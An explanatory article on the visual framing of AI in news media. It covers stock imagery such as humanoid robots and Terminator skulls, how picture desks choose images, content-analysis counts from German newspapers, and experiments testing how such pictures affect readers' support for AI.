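# Terminator Imagery, Robot Stock Photos and the Visual Framing of AI in Journalism

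## The usual pictures of AI and how they reach a news page

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems for tasks that otherwise take human thought, such as writing, translating or recognising a face. Most AI is software and has no appearance of its own, so anyone illustrating a news story about it has to show something else. Often that is a glowing brain, a still from a science fiction film or a humanoid (human-shaped) robot. The choice matters because a picture makes some aspects of a subject prominent and so suggests how to understand or judge it, an effect called visual framing. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, a study of German newspapers and magazines by Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, points out that framing can suggest a judgement without stating one. For example, a metal skull above a story about a chatbot hints at danger even if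 the text doesn't.

*Chatbots & AI Companions* (Chamie, 2026), a June 2026 article from the news agency Inter Press Service, is an ordinary example. It discusses programs that imitate conversation and friendship, and gives a figure of about a billion monthly users of AI chatbots. Most of them type into a text box, but the picture above the article is a stock image from Shutterstock with the file name "androidhuman.jpg" (an android is a robot in human shape).

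The pairing was more dramatic in 2022, when a Google employee claimed that LaMDA, one of the company's chatbots, was sentient. Chubb and Çetin, two researchers writing on a London School of Economics blog, had the impression that images of robot uprising appeared throughout the coverage, most commonly the Terminator, though they give no count. Researchers call such a mismatch between a picture and the article beside it an image-to-text gap. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, Maggie Mustaklem, a designer and doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, said that nobody would put a photo of a pear above an article about apples.

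Mustaklem did not blame journalists much. Stock libraries offer them little else, and the interviewer, Marina Adami, admitted using the same kind of picture. In short, a robot appears above a chatbot story because stock libraries file pictures of robots under "AI", which is the term an editor with a few minutes to spare searches for.

In late 2026, the systems behind most AI news are programs that run on racks of chips in data centres. Many work as agents, which take a goal from a user and carry out a series of steps towards it, such as writing and testing computer code or filling in forms on a website. People use them through text on a screen or a voice from a phone. AI also steers some machines, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* explains that self-driving cars are robots too, and that only a tiny share of robots have a human shape.

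### The recurring motifs

*Better Images of AI* (Dihal and Duarte, 2023) is a guide for people who use pictures of AI, based on roundtables and workshops with more than 100 people from technology, the media, education and other fields. It lists most of the motifs below as things to avoid, but this does not show how common each one is in the news. In the German sample, people appeared more often than robots.

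- White humanoid robot: a shiny figure with a smooth white shell, often in a thinking pose or touching a screen. Some do office work. The examples in AI Myths' *AI = shiny humanoid robots*, a web page about misconceptions, include robots that type, use calculators, write on blackboards and answer calls through a headset.
- Glowing brain: a human brain drawn in light or in printed circuitry, sometimes half flesh and half circuit, sometimes inside the outline of a head.
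- Falling code: columns of characters running down a dark screen. The source is *The Matrix* (1999), a film in which machines have enslaved humanity. To a viewer who misses the reference, Dihal and Duarte note, it is a wall of incomprehensible symbols.
- Blue background: dark or electric blue behind almost any of the other motifs.
- Touching fingers: a robot's hand and a human hand reaching for each other, after Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam*.
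- Red-eyed metal skull: the head of the machine in *The Terminator* without its human skin, with bare teeth and red lights in the eye sockets.

In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), a killing machine that looks like a man travels back in time to murder the mother of a future resistance leader. Skynet, a military computer system that has turned on humanity, sends the machine. HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has a calm voice and a red camera lens, and it kills members of its crew. Headline writers use these names especially when the subject is catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control, extinction or harm on a similar scale.

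Pictures of robots and brains both anthropomorphise AI, giving human form, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. These pictures also often use blue, which, according to Dihal and Duarte, has been associated with technological progress in the richer countries of the Global North since the nineteenth century. In *Images of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the philosopher Alberto Romele, who criticises this imagery, borrows from the historian Michel Pastoureau the idea that blue is popular because it is a weak colour, calming and distant. Romele adds that the United Nations and the European Commission use it for themselves. Many pictures of AI thus pair an alarming object with a soothing background.

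This imagery is old and also appears outside Western newsrooms. Mustaklem told the Reuters Institute that AI pictures from ten to twenty-five years ago look much like today's. Graphics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratories already had the look in the late 1990s. Mustaklem guesses, without having searched the archives deeply, that it took shape in the late 1980s and early 1990s and has since only become more lifelike. The Chinese AI industry's own publicity, the subject of *Imagining machine vision*, is also full of androids with prominent heads, eyes and hands. The Chinese company SenseTime illustrated its city-management products with a suited man's hand reaching out to a hologram of a skyline.

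### The fingers from the Sistine Chapel

The touching hands have the oldest source of any motif on the list, Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*, painted on the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel in the early sixteenth century. God stretches out a finger to give life to Adam, and their fingertips do not quite meet. The AI version usually shows only the hands and makes one of them robotic or digital. Some illustrators add a spark in the gap. Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI, named this image the "AI Creation Meme" and gathered 79 examples, a collection that AI Myths and Romele both cite.

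A picture of human and robot hands modelled on Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam* flatters engineers if the human hand takes God's place, but makes the machine a god if the robot's hand does. Romele analysed one on a European Commission website where visitors could download the Commission's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI. The human hand is on the left and the robot's is on the right, which is God's side of the fresco. But the robot's lit fingertip recalls the alien in Steven Spielberg's *E.T.*, and a transparent touch screen hangs between the hands, so the scene is also a meeting of two conscious beings. Romele traced the picture to iStock, a library owned by Getty Images, and to a Thai illustrator, Kittipong Jirasukhanont. Dihal and Duarte object to all pictures of this kind because the religious echo makes AI seem unknowable and beyond human control. Probably few editors think about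 this when they license one. They have reason enough to buy it because two hands on a blue background fit almost any story about people and machines.

### Why software is hard to photograph

Romele distinguishes three things that a picture of AI can show. It can show the algorithm itself, as code or a diagram, but few lay readers can understand either. It can show a device with AI inside, such as a drone or a car, but a chatbot has no device to show except the reader's own phone. Or it can show what people hope and fear from the technology, as pictures of brains and robots do. Romele finds all three unsatisfying but does not rank the third below the others, because it meets a need that they cannot. Romele's objection to the third kind is to the present stock of pictures, which push viewers towards a ready-made hope or fear and leave them nothing to think about.

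People who look for pictures of AI describe practical difficulties. Brian Runciman, head of content at BCS, the British professional body for computing, remarked in Better Images of AI's *Avoiding toy robots* that automation usually makes a website a little slicker and that users do not want to notice it. That leaves little to photograph. Real robots are not much easier. In a discussion that AIhub (2022) published, a researcher recalled searching desperately for pictures of people using robots and finding either the abstract technology or the application, never both together, and wondered whether somebody should stage the photographs. Adami, writing for the Reuters Institute, named the obvious alternatives, a screen with an open chat window or a company logo, and saw why an abstract robot looks like the safe option by comparison.

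Other subjects have the same problem. DW Innovation's *The visual AI revolution that isn't yet* mentions the black-hooded figure used for cybersecurity and the person at a rainy window used for depression. LSE's *Lessons from prototyping an AI visual pipeline* (2022) describes how four staff members of the American newspaper publishers McClatchy and Gannett had this problem with housing, a beat with plenty of data but few pictures. AI images differ from the hooded figure, which exaggerates a real kind of person, because a robot at a keyboard gives a body to a program that has none.

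### From the library's keywords to the caption

A stock image is a ready-made picture licensed from a library for use with many stories. Its maker uploads it with a title and keywords, and the keywords largely determine who finds it. The cheap, high-volume end of the trade is called microstock, and its keywording is partly automatic, according to Romele and Severo's *Microstock images of artificial intelligence*. Keywords can be loose even in an art library. Bridgeman Images includes "weapon" among the keywords for *The Creation of Adam, from the Sistine Ceiling, 1510 (fresco) (detail)*, which shows the hands of God and Adam.

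Stock libraries have plenty of AI pictures, so what matters is which ones come up first and for which search words. Getty Images returned 27,901 pictures for "Artificial Intelligence" when Romele searched in December 2021. A year earlier, Romele had found that adding "facial recognition" to the search brought up an untroubled businessman using the technology outdoors, while adding "war" brought up two robots and a drone in a ruined red landscape. On iStock's *AI stock photos, images & pictures*, the page customers see when they type "AI", one of the most popular pictures shows a digital brain and a head made from circuit board on dark blue. An editor who scrolls may also find a plainer picture on the same page, a close-up of a woman's hand as she asks a chatbot questions on an office touchscreen.

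The pictures found in a stock library depend heavily on the search term. A stock photo curator told UsabilityGeek, a website about design, that the first word tried often doesn't find the right picture, so the curator looks at the keywords attached to the results and follows those instead. Wageningen University & Research's *How to depict artificial intelligence?* advises the university's staff to try words unrelated to AI that describe another part of their work. This takes time and some idea of what else to look for. A Nigerian researcher at one of Dihal and Duarte's roundtables had tried to imagine a cover for a report on African women in AI and could think of nothing "beyond brains and neurons and blue". Illustrators who sell through these libraries are probably drawn to familiar images too, since a picture that resembles the current top results is safer to draw than one no customer has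 searched for yet.

Next, the picture desk chooses an illustration, or on a small site, whoever is putting the page together does. Runciman told Better Images of AI that the house style favours photographs over drawings, that there is little time, and that a hurried search for a natural-looking photograph of something abstract can end with a toy robot. Many newsrooms prefer photographs so that readers will trust their pictures, and this preference favours robots because they are the form of AI that is easy to photograph. Runciman added that Terminators still appear as visual shorthand.

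Mustaklem told the Reuters Institute that visual communication is a separate department in newsrooms and that it would be very unusual for a reporter to help pick the final photo. Mustaklem suggested that the writer, who knows what the system in the story does, should at least give that department some keywords. The desk may also want something other than accuracy. One participant in the AIhub discussion assumed that a journalist looks for a picture that will attract a general audience to the article.

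Cost narrows the choice further. Getty Images charges 375 Canadian dollars to license *THE CREATION OF ADAM (XXXL with lots of details)*, a digital restoration of a nineteenth-century engraving, and offers volume discounts. Romele observes that many institutions and companies have standing agreements with an image library, and their communications staff routinely use its pictures. A newsroom with such a contract pays little extra for another robot picture, whereas a commissioned photograph involves a fee and a wait. Software has also made searching faster. *Getty Images launches a new AI tool* describes a program that analyses a pasted article and suggests pictures from a stock of 110 million, using the meaning of sentences as well as keywords. It can still suggest only what illustrators and photographers have supplied. Some publishers now generate a picture when they can't find a suitable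 one in the libraries. The British group National World uses Adobe's Firefly for this, according to HoldtheFrontPage's *AI 'not taking work from photographers', says editorial boss*.

The picture also has to fit several shapes. Tangermann (2026), in *Alarming Study Suggests That Using AI Is Turning Humans More Robotic*, reported for the website Futurism on a paper about customer-service chatbots. The page's code specifies a social media version of the picture, 1,200 pixels wide and 630 high, and a small square thumbnail. The Inter Press Service article has a sharing picture of almost the same proportions, 629 by 331. A square cut from the full height of such a picture keeps only a little more than half its width. A single face or skull in the middle still fits, but a photograph with a nurse on the left and a diagnostic screen on the right may lose one of them, and with it the point. Despite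 its headline, the Futurism article shows a row of people in hoodies and masks instead of a robot, and that picture still reads as a row when half of it is cut.

The caption comes last and could undo some of the damage by telling the reader what the picture is, but often it doesn't. The World Economic Forum's *Could a robot be a better writer than a journalist?* (2016) describes a contest between a reporter and Emma, an AI system built for research and analysis. Its caption is a question about what more advanced "robots and AI systems" will mean for us, with a credit to a Reuters photographer but no explanation of what the photograph shows. The caption on Chamie's article repeats the article's theme, that chatbots have moved from science fiction into everyday life. Even the alternative text, which screen readers read aloud to people who cannot see the picture, summarizes the article and does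 not mention an android. When someone shares the story, the sharing data in the page's code supplies the headline, a one-sentence description and the picture, but no caption.

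## Counting what AI news images show

Critics often write as if robot pictures were everywhere. According to AIhub's *Images of AI between fiction and function* (2025), science fiction visuals "have flooded public media". That is an impression. In *The robot or the brain?*, which describes a project to build a program that sorts AI images, Lock calls the evidence for repeated robots and brains anecdotal. Researchers can check such claims with a content analysis, which counts features of a sample of published material by fixed coding rules. For AI pictures, the most useful model is the German study by Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, who coded 818 pictures from six newspapers and magazines. An editor can use the same method on a smaller scale to audit a single publication.

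### Drawing the sample

Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues searched six German newspapers and magazines (*Süddeutsche Zeitung*, *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, *Die Welt*, *taz*, *Der Spiegel* and *Die Zeit*) for illustrated articles with "artificial intelligence" or its German abbreviation, "KI", in the headline or subtitle. They found 125 articles with 150 pictures for 2019, and 464 articles with 668 pictures for the twelve months from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

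Searching only headlines and subtitles keeps out articles that mention AI in passing, and the researchers found nothing to remove when they checked the results by hand. But the search would miss an article whose headline names only ChatGPT, and they did not measure how many articles they lost this way. An editor can measure this with little effort by reading one week's complete output and comparing it with the search results.

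The choice of articles can bias a count of AI images. Krause (2024), in *Robots and Code*, also studied German quality media, but selected articles from January to September 2024 about the risks and dangers of AI. Krause notes that science fiction motifs appear particularly in journalism about such dangers, so this sample cannot represent AI coverage as a whole. An audit that starts with the month in which someone complained about a robot image is similarly biased.

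Sample size matters too. If an auditor draws 100 pictures at random and finds 10 robots, the true share could plausibly be between about 6% and 17%. With 40 robots in 400 pictures, the range narrows to about 7% to 13%. From the smaller sample, the auditor can tell that robots don't dominate a site, but not whether they have become a little rarer since last year.

### Writing the codebook

A codebook lists the things to count, with a definition of each and a rule for doubtful cases. The German study's codebook, *Codebook on Visualizations of Artificial Intelligence in News Media Coverage* (2024), is a good starting point, partly because it shows how much the counts depend on definitions. It has eleven main codes for objects, including people, robots, computers, symbols and nature. Coders normally record only what is in the foreground, and they note each main code once per picture, so three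 engineers beside a robot count as one "human" and one "robot".

The "human" code covers body parts and organs as well as whole people. A glowing brain counts as human, and the touching fingers modeled on Michelangelo's count as a human and a robot. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues report that the people shown were usually the protagonists of the articles, so brains probably did not raise the human count much. A separate main code for the brain would still help anyone auditing for clichés. Portraits of an article's author also count as "human", so a newspaper with many columnists will have a high human count for reasons unrelated to AI.

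The finding that 97% of the robots in 2022/23 were humanoid, up from 80% in 2019, has a similar problem. It relies on the code "cyborg", which includes robotic arms, prostheses and machines that work in direct contact with people, so some of these robots may not have looked very human. The codebook also has no object code for film characters, so a still of the Terminator and a photograph of a hotel's reception robot would get the same object codes. An auditor who wants to count Terminators needs a code for film stills, and perhaps one for whether the figure looks threatening.

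Another code records how each picture was made. Photographs and illustrations together fell from 86% to 74% between the two periods, as collages, data graphics and photorealistic images became more common. The photorealistic category includes AI-generated images, but coders were told to use it for these only if the article labelled them as such or the scene plainly never happened. Other convincing fakes were to be coded as photographs. Döring, Le and Shevtsova (2026) report that news and other non-fiction media increasingly use AI-generated images, so a current codebook needs a separate code for them, and coders should read the credit line. For example, the cover picture of Grittmann, Brink and Kann's *Künstliche Intelligenz im medialen Diskurs* (2025), a working paper on AI in the German media, comes from the stock library Freepik and is credited as AI-generated.

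Identifying frames takes more judgement than identifying objects. The German coders answered six yes-or-no questions about each picture and its text, such as whether the two addressed the benefits of AI or its dangers. Hierarchical cluster analysis then grouped pictures with similar answers. The largest group in both periods stressed benefits (27%, then 22%), and the group that stressed risks stayed about level (22%, then 21%). But the share of pictures coded as addressing dangers rose from 26% to 39%. Much of the increase came from a new group, a tenth of the later pictures, that weighed benefits and risks together.

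Coders judged each picture together with its caption, headline and subtitle, so a smiling engineer below a headline about job losses could count as a risk. These figures therefore do not show how many pictures looked menacing on their own. To measure that, coders would have to judge the pictures without the text.

### Checking that coders agree

If two people independently apply the codebook to the same pictures and get different answers, the count depends on who did the coding. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues trained three coders and measured their agreement on objects with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Their values for objects and formal features ranged from 0.74 to 1.

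The robot count is much more reliable than the frame count. For frames, the researchers used Holsti's coefficient, the share of decisions on which coders agree, because a few disagreements can pull alpha down sharply when almost every picture gets the same answer. But Holsti's coefficient doesn't correct for chance agreement. The question about benefits scored 0.64, and coders answered "yes" for about 41% of pictures. Two people guessing at that rate would agree 52% of the time (0.41² + 0.59²), so the corrected figure is about 0.25 (1 − 0.36/0.48). That question underlies the most common frame in the study. The researchers kept it because the average for all six questions was 0.86, and they warn readers about the low values.

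For a small audit, two colleagues can code the same 50 pictures separately, rewrite the rule that caused most of the disagreements, and test it on different pictures.

### Robots per object, per picture and per article

In both German periods people were the most common objects, at 44% and then 45%. Computers rose from 9% to 13%, and robots fell from 16% to 7%. It is easy to read the last figure as seven robots per hundred pictures, but it is seven per hundred *objects*, and one picture can contain several. The share depends on what goes underneath the line:

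| Robots as a share of | 2019 | 2022/23 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in the pictures | 35 of 219 (16%) | 67 of 1,009 (7%) |
| Pictures | up to 35 of 150 (23%) | up to 67 of 668 (10%) |
| Illustrated articles | up to 35 of 125 (28%) | up to 67 of 464 (14%) |

The 35 is calculated from the published percentage. Since coders noted "robot" once per picture, the middle row should be roughly accurate, while the bottom row assumes that no article had two robot pictures. The share fell by about half or more whichever base is used, but the number of robots nearly doubled because the papers ran many more articles about AI. A regular reader would have seen more robots after ChatGPT than before, which may be one reason critics feel surrounded by them.

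People appear in about 64% of the pictures from 2019 and 68% of those from 2022/23, by the same conversion. People are the usual subject of news photographs anyway, so these figures are less striking than they may seem. *Revealing the Hidden Patterns of News Photos* (2016), a machine analysis of general news, found people in the photos of 60.3% of CNN's articles and 53.2% of Fox News's. Newspapers illustrate a story about an AI company with a picture of its founder, much as they would a story about a bank.

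Someone worried about robot imagery might count only the pictures that try to show AI itself. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues put these at 23% of all images, and robots could account for roughly half of them. So a robot was still a leading choice when German picture desks showed the technology rather than a person.

The researchers suggest that ChatGPT led journalists to picture AI as a program in everyday use instead of an autonomous machine. In the later period, the most common computer elements were computer chips and ChatGPT's screen or logo, at 19% each. The explanation is plausible, but their count cannot separate ChatGPT's influence from other changes, such as more stories about business leaders and politicians.

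### Comparing the picture with the article

Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether images matched their articles and found no striking mismatches. They did not count pictures of people as mismatches because these mostly showed the articles' protagonists. Computers appeared mainly with articles about language and image processing. Robots appeared most often with articles about reinforcement learning, a method that trains systems through rewards and is often used in robotics. In 2022/23, robots made up only 8% of the objects pictured with articles about generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators.

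However, "most frequent" here refers to a rate within each topic. Reinforcement learning had ten objects in 2022/23, three of them robots. Generative AI had 446, of which 37 (8.3%) were robots. The topics add up to about 72 robots, a few more than 67, probably because some articles counted under more than one type of AI. About half of the robots therefore accompanied stories about generative AI, and another 20 accompanied stories about AI in general.

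Generative AI also supplied 54% of all the objects in the comparison, so robots were spread roughly in line with coverage, with no sign that desks favoured them for chatbot stories. This is to be expected if editors use a robot as a general symbol for AI, whatever the article is about. It also makes the study a weaker rebuttal than it first seems. Few stories about generative AI had a robot, as the researchers argue, but a large share of the robots that did appear were on stories about software, as the critics complain.

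An audit can measure the gap more directly by having people code the picture and the text separately, then comparing the results, an approach that *Multi-Modal Framing Analysis of News* (2025) describes as integrative framing analysis. One coder sees only the picture and records what technology it shows, if any. Another reads only the article and does the same. The gap is the number of mismatches divided by the number of pictures that show a technology, which excludes portraits. If 70 of 100 pictures are portraits and 12 of the other 30 don't match their articles, the gap is 40%. Dividing by all 100 would understate it as 12%.

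Each image has to be compared with its own article, because an image can seem to suit the broad topic without matching the text. In coverage of medical AI, for example, Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues considered a robot appropriate only where the text discussed robot assistants in the operating room. Just two articles did, both from 2019. Researchers also need a rule for metaphorical images, such as a labyrinth above a story about regulation, which are not meant to depict a machine.

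A mismatch between an image and its article is not necessarily harmful. AI Myths includes a picture of R2-D2, the small robot from *Star Wars*, on an article about AI for small and medium-sized businesses, and describes such pairings as harmless in themselves and often hilarious. Only an experiment can show how they affect readers.

### Why the counts disagree

In *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025) sorted pictures from AITopics, a collection of AI news and posts run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, Zhai's team found that robots were the most common type of image and became more common from 2015 to 2019. This seems to contradict the German result.

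The dates partly resolve the conflict. That trend ends in 2019, when the German share of robots was still at its higher level, so robots could have become more common until then and less common afterwards. But the two can't be joined into a single curve, because they describe different material. Chen, Zhai and Sun (2024), in *The gendered lens of AI*, also used AITopics and describe its contents more fully: 321,715 articles from 32,091 websites, published from 2010 to 2022. They analysed 28,199 pictures with a single face, of which fewer than two fifths came from mainstream news media. The rest came from technology sites, social media, knowledge-sharing platforms and other sources. Technology coverage can show fewer people to begin with. *Revealing the Hidden Patterns of News Photos* found that Fox News's technology coverage concentrated on products.

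The methods differ as well. Zhai and colleagues used a neural network, ResNet50, to turn each picture into a string of numbers, and a second program to sort pictures with similar numbers into ten groups, which they then looked at and interpreted. A picture of an engineer with a robot can belong to only one group, whereas the German coders would record both the engineer and the robot. The choice of network can also change the groups significantly, as it did in an experiment by Zhang and Peng cited in *Detecting Cultural Differences in News Video Thumbnails via Computational Aesthetics* (2025). Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues add that Zhai and colleagues did not name all the outlets or their countries, or explain the automated coding in detail, which makes the data hard to judge.

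To count faces by machine, Chen and colleagues labelled 2,000 pictures by hand and trained a program to tell human faces from human-like ones, such as robots and cartoons. When they checked the program, its accuracy was 91%, but its precision was only 0.64, meaning that about a third of the pictures it assigned to the target class did not belong there. Combined with its recall of 0.75, these figures imply that the target class made up only about 13% of the test pictures, so the program probably had trouble with the human-like faces. A second program, for posture and gesture, did barely better than chance, so the researchers coded those features by hand.

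After correcting for the first program's errors, Chen and colleagues classed 21,595 of the single faces as human and the remaining 6,604 as human-like. Those 6,604 make up 23% of the pictures with one face but 7% of the 95,833 pictures they extracted from the articles.

Pictures in American and Chinese newspapers are more like those in German ones. Kong's *Artificial intelligence in news photographs* (2019) compared the two countries' press, and Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues report that people appeared in 72% of the pictures in *The New York Times* and 85% of those in *China Daily*. These are shares of pictures, so the comparable German figure is 64% to 68%, not 45%. Kong also found that pictures of AI applications typically showed humanoid robots.

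Counts of men and women vary just as much. Chen and colleagues classed 83.5% of the human faces as male. In the German pictures, the male share was 50% in 2019 and 62% in 2022/23, but the researchers thought the difference was too small to call male dominance. *The images in the media discourse of the information on Artificial Intelligence* examined 6,466 images from Spanish media between 2017 and 2021 and found that women were under-represented.

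Newer counts are scarce. Elke Grittmann and Lina Brink planned one for eight German national media after the launch of ChatGPT, but they had not finished it when Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues wrote their April 2025 paper. Brink and Grittmann's published discourse analysis addresses a different question, how journalism treats AI and social inequality. Research on text is much further along. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) comes with 12,924 news articles from 12 sources, annotated for features such as the moral of the story and whether its tone is positive or negative. The German image count stops in October 2023, so an editor who wants figures for 2026 will probably have to do the counting.

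### What a search engine can show

Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues open their paper by quoting the campaign group Better Images of AI: "Type 'AI images' into your search engine and you will notice a pattern." The pattern is real, and hurried editors see it too. A results page can be a proper sample if the researcher fixes the search term, the date and the number of results, and others have used this method to count humanoid figures by race.

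But the search is a poor guide to what newspapers print. It finds only pictures that somebody has labelled "AI". A portrait of a computer scientist above an article about AI is probably labelled with the scientist's name instead, so the most common kind of picture in the German papers hardly turns up. The results also don't show how often publications used a picture, if they used it at all. Mustaklem, quoted by the Reuters Institute, calls the usual AI visuals "a one-size-fits-all sci-fi fantasy". This may well be fair to the search results and still exaggerate what is in the papers.

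One weakness of content analyses is that they usually give every picture the same weight. The tenth issue of *Der Spiegel* in 2026 had the words "Deadly Intelligence" on its cover. *Forget the killing machine*, an article from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, criticises the cover as a throwback to old fears of powerful tools. A count like the German one would include the cover as one picture among hundreds, although people who never opened the magazine could see it at a newsstand. An auditor can allow for this by recording where each picture ran and how large it was, and by reporting covers and homepage leads separately.

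## Testing what a picture does to readers

Suppose a news site has illustrated its chatbot stories with robots for a year, and a survey then shows that its readers fear AI more than other people do. The pictures may have frightened them, but the site's articles may also be gloomier than those elsewhere, or the site may attract anxious readers. An experiment rules out the last two explanations. The researcher keeps the article the same, changes only the picture, and randomly assigns readers to each version. In large groups, differences in age, politics and earlier opinions roughly even out. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the picture is the likely cause.

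### Separating the picture from the words

Swapping the picture on a single article shows how the change affects readers of that article. A red-eyed skull may affect readers differently above a warning than above a product review, so researchers often test every picture with every text. They can then calculate the main effect of each factor, picture or text, averaged over the other, and the interaction, or how the effect of one depends on the other.

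Suppose a picture of a skull lowers readers' support for AI by 0.3 points beside a gloomy article and raises it by 0.3 beside a cheerful one, perhaps because it looks like a joke there. The skull's main effect, which averages the two, would be zero even though the picture changed both groups' answers.

Research on war reporting offers a good model for such tests. In *A Clearer Picture*, Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2015) gave 1,082 American adults material about the conflict in the Central African Republic, which most of them knew little about. Some saw only a photograph, either of victims or of armed militants. Some read only an article, which stressed the duty to intervene, the risks of intervening, or neither. The rest saw a photograph and an article together, in matching and mismatched pairs. The researchers had used pilot experiments to choose photographs that people found equally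 arousing, ambiguous and newsworthy, so that one would not have a stronger effect simply because it was more striking.

When shown alone, the photograph of victims produced more support for military intervention than the photograph of militants (4.43 against 4.09 on a seven-point scale). When shown with an article, the photograph no longer affected support for intervention, but the text did. Support was 4.66 with the version about duty and 4.43 with the version about risk. The photograph still affected how likely people said they were to donate money. A picture's effect can therefore depend on whether people read the article and on what the researcher asks them afterwards. This matters for AI stories because many people see only the picture and headline on social media.

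Geise and Xu (2025), in *Effects of Visual Framing in Multimodal Media Environments*, reviewed 552 articles on visual framing and looked closely at 72 studies that measured effects. Very little research of this kind concerns AI, and only one large experiment appears to have varied pictures of AI separately from the words beside them.

### Film villains and voice assistants

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, ran an experiment within a nationally representative online survey of 1,936 US adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI that mentioned computers "being able to think for themselves". One group read nothing else. A second group also read a sentence about progress (some people say that AI can make life safer and better), a third instead read one about danger (some say that it "could spell the end of humanity"), and a fourth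 read both sentences in random order.

The researchers crossed these four texts with four picture conditions:

- no picture
- voice assistants: a photograph of an Amazon Echo Dot, the speaker that runs Alexa, and the logo of Apple's Siri
- real robots: one made by SoftBank and one by Huawei, both somewhat human-like but not enough to be eerie
- film villains: the Skynet logo with a Terminator, and Ultron, the murderous robot in *Avengers: Age of Ultron*

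People then said how much they supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI altogether. The researchers reversed the scores for the ban question and averaged all three into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

The text made a small difference. Support averaged 2.59 among people who read only the progress sentence and 2.41 among those who read only the danger sentence, the only significant difference between the text groups. People who read neither sentence averaged 2.50, and those who read both averaged 2.55.

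Bingaman and colleagues predicted that voice assistants and real robots would raise support and that film villains would lower it, but they found no significant main effect of pictures (p = .25). If pictures made no difference, gaps at least this large would still appear by chance in about a quarter of such experiments. The published figures imply that no two picture groups differed by more than about 0.12 points on the four-point range. With around 480 people per picture group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations, so it would almost certainly have detected a large average effect but could have missed a smaller one.

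However, picture and text interacted significantly (p = .01). The interaction was small, with a partial eta squared of .01, so it explained about 1% of the variation in answers after setting aside the other effects. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the voice assistants with the progress sentence and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the film villains with the danger sentence.

### How large the gap really is

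The gap between 2.70 and 2.22 is 0.48 points. To compare it with results on other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their average. The two groups' standard deviations, 0.78 and 0.90, combine to 0.84 (√((0.78² + 0.90²)/2)), so the gap is about 0.57 standard deviations. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the first group would support AI more than a randomly chosen person from the second about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

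That effect is respectable for one sentence and two pictures, but it can't be attributed to the Terminator alone, because the two groups also read different sentences. An editor usually chooses a picture for an article that is already written, so the useful comparison is between people who read the same sentence. Readers of the danger sentence averaged 2.41 across all four picture conditions, and those who saw the film villains averaged 2.22, so the other three groups must have averaged about 2.48. By this estimate, the villains lowered support by about a quarter of a point, or a little under 0.3 standard deviations. The voice assistants beside the progress sentence raised support by about 0.15 points compared with the other picture conditions for that sentence.

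Even these smaller figures are probably too high, because they come from the most extreme of 16 groups, and picking the extremes partly selects for luck. Each group had about 120 people, few enough that luck alone typically moves a group's average by about 0.08 points. If neither the pictures nor the sentences had any effect, the highest and lowest of 16 such groups would still differ by about 0.29 points on average.

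The interaction is probably not all luck, though. The test that produced p = .01 takes all 16 groups into account, and the highest and lowest groups were also plausible ones. Since the sentences had an effect of their own, we would expect the highest group to be among those who read about progress and the lowest among those who read about danger. But if the pictures had no effect, there would be only a one in sixteen chance that the highest group saw voice assistants and the lowest saw film villains.

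Bingaman and colleagues suggest that matching words and pictures reinforce each other because people use the words to interpret the picture. They had asked whether pictures and text would interact but had not predicted how, so this explanation came after the result. The experiment by Powell and colleagues found no significant interaction between photograph and text, either for support for intervention (p = .31) or for intentions to act (p = .54), although Bingaman and colleagues cite it as finding that matching pairs had the strongest effects. The AI result therefore has less support from earlier work than it seems to, and it needs repeating.

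The villain pictures lowered support beside the danger sentence but had almost no effect on average, so they must have lowered it little, if at all, beside the other three texts taken together. If this result holds up, a Terminator above a frightening article might make readers slightly more hostile to AI, while the same picture above a neutral explainer might have no measurable effect on their support.

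The setting was also very unlike a news page. People read a sentence or two instead of an article, saw the pictures only once, and answered immediately. This was more than two years before ChatGPT came out, and the researchers suggest that respondents may have known too little about AI to tell what the pictures implied. People who now use a chatbot every week might recognize what a picture implies more readily, or they might ignore it because they know what a chatbot looks like.

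Different readers may also react differently. Bingaman and colleagues tested whether the effects varied with gender, education, age, political party and attendance at religious services. Five of the 15 interactions they tested were significant, when about one would be expected by chance. Three of the five involved pictures, two with gender and one with age. But the researchers don't report the direction of the differences, so an editor can't use them to predict how a particular audience will react.

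The experiment measured only support for AI research, so its score doesn't capture the most common complaint about robot pictures. Mustaklem, the Oxford researcher whom the Reuters Institute interviewed, worries that they may confuse readers and add to misconceptions about AI. A reader could conclude from a picture that chatbots have bodies and still support AI research as much as before.

### Friendly robots and human-like words

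Three later papers are less directly relevant. In *How multimodal narrative and visual representations of human-like service robots shape attitudes*, Daruwala (2025) used pictures only together with a video and a story. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) ran two experiments in Germany, one with an article and one with a chatbot. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) rewrote articles and added no pictures.

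| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers varied | Does it isolate pictures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | 1,936 | Pictures and text, separately | Yes |
| Daruwala | 228 | Video, pictures and story together, or none of them | No |
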